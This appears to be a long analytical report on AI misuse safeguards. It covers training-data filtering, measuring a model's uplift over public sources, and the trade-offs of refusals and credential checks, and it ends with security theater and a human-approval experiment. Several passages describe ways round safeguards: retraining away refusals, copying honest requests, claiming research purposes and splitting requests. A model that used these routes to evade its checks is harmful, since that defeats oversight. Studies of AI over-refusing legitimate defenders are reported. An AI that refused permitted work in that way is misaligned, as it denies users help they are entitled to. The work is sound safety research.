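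Wallace and colleagues measured what an attacker could get from a finished model. A developer can also try to reduce what an attacker could get by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology, and compared the two groups as a deletion test of the data filter.

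The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which was more than ten times what existing safeguards added after the main training could withstand.

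An attacker who controls the files can switch off a filter program and train away a refusal without supplying the knowledge himself. If the training data was filtered, however, he has to supply it by finding suitable documents and paying for the training. The data filter is therefore still a check after he has downloaded the model, although a weak one. The researchers tried at most 300 million tokens, and an attacker who used more might succeed.

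O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when they placed it in the prompt, as a search tool might do. The filter kept the knowledge out of the model's memory but left its ability to read and reason. Data filtering can protect a great deal against an adversary who has no documents and can't search for them, but if he already has a complete manual, the model can still help him understand it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining data filtering with other defenses.

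An evaluator who questions a filtered model without giving it any documents will miss this gap. Wallace and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by letting gpt-oss browse the web during its biology training, since a real attacker would have a browser. The fairest test of a filtered model would likewise supply the documents an adversary could easily find.

Size is another reason for caution, since gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and it might learn more from small amounts of dangerous text that slip past the filter. Data filtering also suits some subjects better than others. Developers can leave out papers on a few dangerous pathogens and still have a useful model, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so removing everything relevant would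 ruin the model for programming. Filtering also can't help with models that developers have already released.

A developer who relies on data filtering should still test the filtered model as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by assuming an adversary who can retrain it and supply it with documents.

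## Auditing refusals: what an answer adds to what the asker can already get

A user who talks to a model on its developer's servers can't retrain it or switch off its filters, so when it refuses, he has to do without its answer. But if a library book or another model would give him the same help for the same effort, the refusal protects nothing, however hard it is to trick the model into answering. An auditor of refusals therefore has to compare the answer with the best the asker could do without it.

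### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model's help adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose 1 in 100 people who attempt some harmful task succeed with search engines and books, and 4 in 100 succeed when they also have a model's help. The uplift is 3 percentage points, or a fourfold increase. Researchers report it both ways, but the ratio alone can mislead, because a rise from 1 in a million to 4 in a million is also fourfold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. For example, a model that gives a beginner confident but wrong advice can leave him worse off than a search engine would.

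Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied this comparison to open-weight models. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their procedure. The analyst specifies the threat model, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines the defenses already in place. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the release adds, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainty.

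The steps about defenses are easy to skip. An answer about where to buy a dangerous material adds little if every supplier checks its buyers, but a lot if it also explains how to get past the check.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found too little evidence to tell how much risk open models added. They also found that people disagreed partly because earlier studies had covered different steps in assessing that risk and made different assumptions. An auditor can apply the same steps to a refusal by assessing how much risk answering the question would add, instead of how much releasing the model would add.

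### What "it is on the internet anyway" leaves out

An answer can save the asker most of the work even when the information is already online, though people often call a refusal pointless in that case. Suppose a thief wants to open a particular model of electronic safe, and everything he needs is online, scattered across a technical manual, a locksmiths' forum and a recorded talk. He first has to find the three sources, which is hard if he doesn't know the trade name for the part he is after. Then he has to combine them into one method, and notice and correct a mistake about his model in one of the forum posts. When the lock still doesn't open, he needs someone to ask what he sees and tell him what to try next.

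Once a would-be safecracker has found the safe's manual, refusing to recite it protects nothing, but refusing to coach him might still protect the safe. He can't ask the manual questions, and asking them on a forum could expose him. The auditor should therefore consider each kind of help separately.

Sometimes the danger comes entirely from putting public facts together. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, models should not give out private information about people, even when it is available online. This check can protect someone even though the asker could look the information up. Suppose a woman has moved to get away from a violent former partner. Her new employer's website names the town, a running club's results show where she trains, and a neighbor's photo shows her street. All three pages are public, but nobody has published a record of where she lives and when she is out. That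 record is what the check guards, and her former partner doesn't have it until somebody compiles it.

An auditor who tested each fact separately would find that the man could get it, and would approve all three answers. The auditor has to test the whole record and also consider scale, because a determined man might assemble one such record in a weekend, while a model could assemble thousands. OpenAI's red lines, which take priority over its other rules, separately rule out using its models for mass surveillance. The privacy rule protects much less when the request is for a single fact on an easily found page. It also protects little when the user pastes in a finished directory, which the model may transform under OpenAI's exception for users' own text.

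### Answers compared with web searches

In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, tried to measure what models add to public sources. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were copies altered to remove their safety training. Each prompt asked for help with terrorism in a single message, with no attempt to trick the model.

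About a third of the responses gave practical help with building weapons or preparing attacks meant to kill many people, and that help went beyond what a normal web search would provide. Models refused 57% of the requests outright. In another 15% of cases, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, so a test that checked only the first sentence would have counted those answers as safe.

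To compare the models' answers with public sources, the testers used an AI agent to run equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time. They then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public sources.

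This comparison answers the objection that the information is already on the internet much better than a count of refusals does, because the baseline includes some finding and assembling. But counting models with at least one response above the baseline is a generous measure. The models gave about 90 responses each on average, and a model that exceeded the baseline once counts the same as one that did so every time. The graders also only compared texts, and nobody tried to use them. The pilot shows that some answers contain more than a search would find, but not how many more attackers would succeed with them.

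### Trials with novices

Better answers from an AI model don't always lead to better laboratory results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it remained unclear whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't do otherwise.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The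 models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what the classifiers would withhold.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Those numbers are too small to show whether the models helped or hurt. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

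So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes the 5.2% and the 6.6% weak evidence for skeptics. The top of the plausible range is more informative because it suggests that a fivefold increase is unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models.

Lack of hands-on skill seemed to explain the small effect, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another cause, found by reading the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank before assembling them, and many requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) finished the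 task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the completion rate to 41% (12 of 29).

The models had often given wrong advice on a step that needs only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A refusal that withheld little useful help in the summer of 2025 might therefore withhold much more now.

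Models were already a large help with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%, while novices with models had over 17%. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, and most answers were still wrong. For one task, the researchers gave participants the standard paper on the subject, and they think this changed the task from searching the literature to interpreting it. An auditor can do the same to separate a model's help with finding information from its help with understanding it.

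The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also describes AI systems that plan and carry out physical experiments themselves, so the difference may not last.

Amazon ran a larger trial with a stricter definition of uplift, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 527 people with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine and another used an unreleased model. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, so that help with improving a plan could be measured separately from help with creating one. Experts scored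 the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

An excellent answer can add little to what a search engine offers. Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if some score rose by at least 10% of its range, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. For the chemical plans, experts rated the model's instruction expert-level in 69% of cases but still found no material uplift.

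The standard could also miss real help, since a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not meet it. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of what would have happened. After the trial, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filter, ran the test again, and no longer found uplift above the threshold. That comparison reverses a deletion test by adding safeguards instead of removing them.

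Older results are weak evidence about current models. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by RAND, a research organization, that found no significant difference between teams with and without a model (p = 0.64). The study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

These trials compare a model with the internet, but someone whom a hosted model refuses can also turn to an open-weight one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used an open-weight model as the baseline. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was small and contained a large outlier, so it can't show which model helped more. Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material help with such planning.

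Even a reliable uplift figure doesn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Hong's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But forecasts are no substitute for a trial. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models in Hong's trial would complete the core tasks, and about 5% did.

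### How many successes a refusal prevents

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a developer could turn such evidence into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, testers try to get past an AI assistant's safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer then puts the result into an uplift model with three steps:

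1. Estimate the existing risk without the assistant, from the time it takes to cause the harm and the willingness of novices to spend that time.
2. Estimate the risk with the assistant deployed, first without safeguards and then with the extra effort that the safeguards demand.
3. Subtract the existing risk from the risk with safeguards.

The third step gives the risk that deployment adds. That risk might be almost zero because refusals block a dangerous ability, or because the model has no such ability. To judge a refusal, the auditor needs to tell these cases apart by using the same figures to subtract the risk with safeguards from the risk without them.

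Suppose 1,000 people attempt a serious crime, and 4% succeed with a model's help, 3.5% with the best rival open-weight model, and 1% with public sources. If the model answers everybody, 40 succeed. If it refuses and they all use public sources instead, 10 succeed, so the refusal prevents 30 successes.

Now suppose that 60% of them switch to the rival. Those 600 people have 21 successes and the other 400 have 4, which makes 25. The refusal prevents 15 successes, half as many as before, although the model and its refusals haven't changed. If r is the share who switch, the number prevented is:

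1,000 × [0.04 − 0.035r − 0.01(1 − r)] = 30 − 25r

The next table also varies how good the rival is.

| Share who switch to the rival | Prevented if 2.5% succeed with the rival | Prevented if 3.5% succeed | Prevented if 4% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| Everybody | 15 | 5 | 0 |

A refusal protects nothing only when an alternative source is just as good and everyone uses it. A critic who shows that an equally good source exists must still show that everyone uses it.

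The share who switch is probably the hardest number to estimate. The rival's refusals may not discourage many people. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to analyze its attacker's log, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. But the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so a switcher has to rent machines or find a company that hosts the model. This can take as little as an afternoon, but some people will give up.

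The table also assumes that refusals always work. If a fifth of the attackers get past them, regardless of what they would have done after a refusal, refusals prevent 12 successes instead of 15. The table also assumes that the same 1,000 people try either way, but some people who would never have looked for a rival model might try if this one answers readily.

A developer can also use this kind of calculation to excuse itself too easily. Suppose the only two developers offer equally good models. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would prevent nothing while the other answers, because everybody would switch. If both refuse, they prevent 30 successes. Likewise, closing only the shop's password route or only its order route gained nothing, but closing both gained 495 hours. The auditor should therefore calculate what the refusals achieve together, as well as what each achieves alone.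 A developer may also have moral reasons to refuse that don't depend on the count.

### How long the benefit lasts

The rival's success rate rises as open-weight models improve, so the auditor also needs to know how far these models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which tracks the gap, includes an estimate from October 16, 2026 of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

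The gap looks shorter on Epoch AI's general capability index, a broader measure. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and compares the difference in scores to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

None of these studies measured how much a model helps a criminal, so open-weight models could take more or less time to catch up on a particular crime. If the delay is similar to those in the studies, the table's columns can be read as rough points in time. Suppose the closed model comes out when 2.5% of attackers succeed with the best open-weight rival, and everybody it refuses switches to that rival. Its refusal prevents 15 successes per 1,000 attempts at first and none once a rival catches up, perhaps four to seven months later.

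Refusals that delay attackers by a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. As long as only closed models can do this, their refusals give browser developers time to speed up the delivery of fixes. Once an open-weight model can do it, the refusals protect users only from attackers who don't use that model.

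The value of refusing one particular kind of help expires, but refusals as a whole don't become useless on a fixed date, because the developer's next model will probably be ahead of its rivals again. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm can follow. It tells developers to test again when they change a model's training, tools or form of release. An auditor of refusals should also test again when a rival releases a model, because that can change the result even if the developer's own model stays the same.

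### Requests that an attacker can copy

The askers so far have all been attackers, but real models get the same questions from people with good reasons to ask, such as the Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in. The models must answer or refuse before anyone knows how the asker will use the answer. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a 2026 paper, examines what follows when an attacker can imitate an honest request and the conversation leading up to it.

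Suppose a safeguard lets through 90% of the requests that honest professionals make. An attacker who copies those requests word for word also gets an answer 90% of the time, and a more accurate filter won't help, because the copies are identical to the originals. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* calculates the minimum help that attackers can get, in the worst case, from a model that still gives useful answers.

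The paper calls the result a trilemma because a developer can't offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once. The developer can give everybody weaker answers, give everybody good answers and accept that attackers will get some of them, or give good answers only to people it has reason to trust.

This result is about guarantees, and many real attackers are careless. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, though the technical content was the same. A refusal that depends on the stated purpose mostly stops people who admit to a bad one. However, this comparison may overstate the effect of claiming research, because the research wording also leaves out the admission of harmful intent. The pilot also included a neutral wording, and comparing the research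 claim with that would show the effect of the claim alone.

Claims of good purpose can also backfire. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes 2,390 real interactions from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from legitimate defenders, but 12.2% were refused outright, as were 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. Refusal was 2.72 times more likely when a prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

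Campbell's team had expected phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" to reduce refusals. When they rewrote refused prompts without such language, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that models take a statement of authorization as a sign that the task is dangerous.

In one of the two studies, claiming that a request was for research was associated with more help on requests designed to be harmful. In the other, truthfully stating authorization was associated with less help for defenders. The studies used different prompts, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. An attacker can try both wordings and keep whichever works, but a defender may not have time to experiment during an incident.

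### Checking the person or the content

One solution is to check something that the user can't just type. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories and giving each category only to users whose verified credentials match it. Despite its title, the paper leaves open how to verify people and where to draw the categories. OpenAI's Daybreak program for approved security workers applies a similar idea.

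According to the paper on copyable context, a credential helps if it is hard to copy and predicts what the holder will do with the answer. A working phone number predicts very little, since attackers have phones too, but a confirmed job on a hospital's security team predicts more.

Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers ask for the same analysis of malicious code. A model that answers 90% of the requests helps 855 defenders and 45 attackers. If an approval program admits the same 855 defenders but only 2 of the attackers, it keeps the benefit and removes most of the harm. Those 2 attackers still get full answers, and excluding them would require more than a credential that defenders are more likely to hold than attackers.

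A credential check also needs auditing, starting with who already has a credential. A malicious employee of an approved company has passed the check before he types anything, so it gives no protection against him unless the developer also monitors what he asks. He may gain more from each answer than a beginner would, since Hong and colleagues suggest that people with expertise can recognize a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Their trial tested novices, so it can't show how much a model would help someone like him.

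The alternative is to disregard what users say about themselves. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, wrote two requests for the same actions, including copying sensitive files from cloud storage and erasing the logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

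Experts using the framework rate what a request would accomplish, whatever reason the user gives. They rate how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would show, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Scanning a private program for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack. Writing code to exploit those weaknesses contributes more, and finding live targets and attacking them nearly completes it. The expertise rating helps compare the answer with public sources, because an answer that takes little skill may add nothing to what an internet search would find.

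Under such a rule, an attacker gains nothing by lying about his purpose, but he gets whatever a defender would get for the same request. The developer is still making a choice within the trilemma, which is to withhold some useful answers from everyone. How many it withholds depends on its tolerance for risk, which Linder and colleagues leave to each organization.

Their ratings apply to one request at a time. They warn that an attacker can split an attack into small requests that each look harmless, so they recommend additional controls that apply to requests as a group. The violent man looking for his former partner could split his request this way, asking for her town, her running club and her street in three separate conversations.

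## What empty checks cost: evidence on security theater and false assurance

A safety check that protects nothing can still do harm, depending on who feels safer because of it and what they decide as a result. A developer may consider such a check harmless because it delays users by only a few seconds and makes some of them feel safer. The evidence comes from AI tools, airports, building sites and courtrooms.

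### Feeling secure and being secure

According to Barry Popik's *Security Theater*, a short history of the phrase, Schneier (2003) was the first to use "security theater", in *Beyond Fear*. The idea depends on the difference between feeling secure and being secure. People can feel safe in danger or afraid when safe, so a measure can change how they feel without changing the danger.

Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, gives the example of office building guards who check that each visitor has a photo ID. If the guards don't compare the card with anything, the check is empty, because an intruder has a photo ID too. The check would protect something if they compared the card with a list of expected visitors.

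Empty checks and security theater don't always coincide. The null check that somebody wanted Microsoft to add to a Windows function would have protected almost nothing, but it wouldn't have reassured the public, since few people would have heard of it. Some theater does offer protection, and Schneier (2007) defends some of it in *In Praise of Security Theater*. Some hospitals put radio tags on newborn babies' ankles that set off an alarm if a baby passes the ward doors. The United States had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, with about 4 million births a year, so a baby's risk was about 1 in 375,000. Schneier thinks the tags mainly reassure mothers, who fear abduction more than the risk justifies, and that a cheap measure is worth having if it brings their fear closer to the actual risk.

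The same reasoning counts against security theater when people already feel safer than they are. Unlike a mother at the hospital, the shop's developer is responsible for the security in question. If the secrecy line in the chatbot's prompt reassures him, he has less reason to move the password.

People correct such mistakes when they see enough results. In *The Feeling and Reality of Security* (2008), Schneier compares a new burglar alarm, which people can judge by crime rates, with an antiterrorism system in a country that had no attacks before or after introducing it. Nobody can tell from that record whether the system works. Herley makes the same point about unfalsifiable claims.

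### What the airport tests found

Investigators can test a security check by staging an attack instead of waiting for a real one. In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

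The official account is vaguer. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told a Senate committee that September about covert tests at eight airports. The results were secret, so Roth could say only that they were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight. These were probably the tests that ABC had reported, but ABC described expert teams at dozens of airports, while Roth's testers were auditors without special training. The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had told Congress in 2013 that its expert testers were like "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. If ordinary auditors got the weapons through, doing so did not require that expertise.

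By ABC's figures, the checkpoints stopped about 4% of the attempts, and with only 70 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%. The checkpoint was therefore very weak against these testers, but it wasn't empty, because a passenger who arrives at the airport with a weapon still has to get it onto the plane. The tests also didn't measure deterrence. Testers don't risk prison as terrorists do, and the 70 attempts don't include people who never tried because of that risk. Roth wanted TSA to repair the checkpoint, and said there was "no easy substitute" for it.

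A program to spot dangerous passengers by their behavior is harder to judge. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how TSA officers watched for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for each. Enough points led to a search and questioning, and more led to a call to the police. TSA had spent about $900 million on the program since 2007.

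At 49 airports over two years, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. The recorded reasons for arrest included false documents, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Other agencies rarely told TSA how their investigations ended, so TSA didn't know whether it had ever caught a terrorist.

The Department of Homeland Security had commissioned a study that found officers were between 4 and 52 times as likely to find a high-risk passenger by watching behavior as by choosing at random, depending on the definition of high risk. GAO found that the comparison wasn't fair. Officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Those passengers also started with few points or none, while passengers chosen for their behavior already had enough for a search. Both groups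 needed the same total before an officer called the police, so those chosen for their behavior were more likely to meet a police officer and be arrested. At one airport, officers made the random choices by calling out whatever number came to mind, so the choices weren't truly random.

GAO also looked at reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people recognized deception 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing. The department disputed GAO's analysis. GAO concluded that TSA hadn't shown, after ten years of trying, that behavior can reveal a terrorist, but it did not rule out the possibility. TSA later revised its list of suspicious behaviors, and according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behaviors on the revised list.

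Roth calls the program a questionable investment, but he mentions two officials who stopped terrorists after noticing something odd. In 1999 a customs officer ordered a search of a nervous driver's car and found explosives, and in 2001 an immigration officer turned away a man who was meant to join the September 11 hijackers. Both cases predate the program, and two successes don't show how many innocent people officers would stop on similar suspicions.

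This program isn't an empty check, because a terrorist in the security line doesn't already have what the officers are guarding. It may still be worthless, because the officers may not be able to recognize him. Finding out whether they can requires a fair experiment, since nobody could tell from the program's threat model alone.

### Safety work that cannot find a problem

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance About Safety*, call it "probative blindness" when safety work makes people more confident even though it could not have revealed a problem. The people doing the work may be honest and thorough, but they would have got the same result if the system had been dangerous.

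Probability theory gives a way to measure this. When a system passes a test, the odds that it is safe should change as follows:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a safe system passes ÷ chance that an unsafe system passes)

Suppose the shop's developer tests whether the chatbot will repeat its prompt word for word. Before the test, he is 50% confident that the password is safe. A safe chatbot passes 99% of the time, but one that would reveal the password if asked to translate its prompt into French passes 90% of the time. A pass should raise his confidence to only 52%. If he also asks for translations and summaries, and an unsafe chatbot then passes 20% of the time, a pass should make him 83% confident. A forty-page report on the word-for-word test might make his manager 95% confident, and nearly all of that increase would be false assurance.

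Part of the explanation may be that safety work has purposes other than preventing injuries. Rae and Provan (2019) argue in *Safety work versus the safety of work* that what organizations do to manage safety is primarily a performance, though it may also help prevent injuries. A company may need to satisfy a regulator or a customer, and a test report can do that even if the test could not have found anything.

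Rae and other colleagues named the result "safety clutter" in 2018. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their definition, which covers procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work safer. Rae's group described three ways clutter arises, all of which have equivalents in AI systems. A company can duplicate a check, as when two teams each require the same review of a new tool. It can generalize a check too far, for example by requiring approval for every command after one command deleted a database. It can also specify a check in too much detail, for example by listing forty forbidden files in a folder that the operating system already blocks.

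Clutter lasts because adding a check is much easier than removing one. According to myosh, a company that sells safety software, none of the organizations in one set of case studies required evidence before adding a safety activity. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports the same pattern on building sites. After a serious accident, companies often imposed broad rules that also covered work without the relevant danger. Some rules then stayed in place out of habit long after the work had changed. Incentives probably contribute too, because a manager who removes a check shortly before an accident will have to explain that decision but would not have to explain keeping a useless check.

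Rae's group lists lost time, cynicism and "surface compliance" among the costs. In surface compliance, people complete the steps without attending to their purpose, which can spoil checks that would otherwise work. For example, an employee who has learned that nine of his ten approval forms are pointless may stop reading the tenth.

### An experiment with planted dangerous commands

Coding agents that ask permission for each step produce this kind of routine. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. A test of whether users notice dangerous commands would have to include some.

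Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

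The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The other numbers below follow by subtraction.

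| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier together block 943 commands. Without the classifier, that number falls to 143, but without the testers it falls only to 937. Human approval was therefore a weak check by itself and added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only about 5% of those it missed, so a company can't assume that a person will catch what the classifier misses.

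A user's approval is also poor evidence that a command is safe. If people approve about 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.1. If the classifier lets nearly all safe commands through, its approval multiplies those odds by about 9.

The testers were hired for a session in a test environment, where a bad command could destroy nothing they cared about. Developers working on their own code, with their own databases at risk, might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, however, so the two sets of sessions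 may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic sells the classifier but does not report how often the classifier wrongly blocks safe commands. Buyers need that rate too, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The missing rate does not affect the drop from 17% to 5%, which compares people with people. That drop is the most useful finding for anyone who relies on approval prompts. It suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective.

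### Rules that put a person in charge

Governments similarly count on a check to work when they require a person to oversee an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

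Restrictions on solely automated decisions often change nothing. In criminal courts and child welfare, a person usually already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency may be able to comply by having an employee sign whatever the algorithm recommends.

People who do have real discretion often use it badly. Police officers in London judged the matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Human review isn't always useless, though. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their algorithm's errors. Most of this research is about algorithms that predict or match, and it predates today's AI agents, but the results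 of Anthropic's experiment are consistent with it.

Green's larger complaint is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but let judges use it on the condition that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, the doubts about its accuracy still matter.

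Putting a person in charge of a system also gives others someone to blame when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green shows that officials and courts cite human oversight when they justify these systems. This doesn't quite prove that the oversight rules led to the systems' adoption, since the Wisconsin court might have found another reason to allow COMPAS. Still, the harm is serious if even a few agencies would otherwise have demanded a better algorithm. An empty check in an AI product could have the same effect by helping a risky feature pass a safety review.

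### Does false confidence make people take more risk?

According to the theory of risk compensation, people who feel better protected behave less carefully. If a check cuts the risk of each action by a fraction s, and people respond by increasing their risky actions by a fraction c, total harm is multiplied by (1 − s)(1 + c). A check that halves the risk therefore still reduces harm unless people at least double their risky actions. For an empty check, s is zero, so any increase in risky actions raises total harm by the same fraction.

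Researchers have disputed the size of c for fifty years. Peltzman (1975) concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American car safety rules had not lowered the road death rate, because drivers had offset them by taking more risks. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

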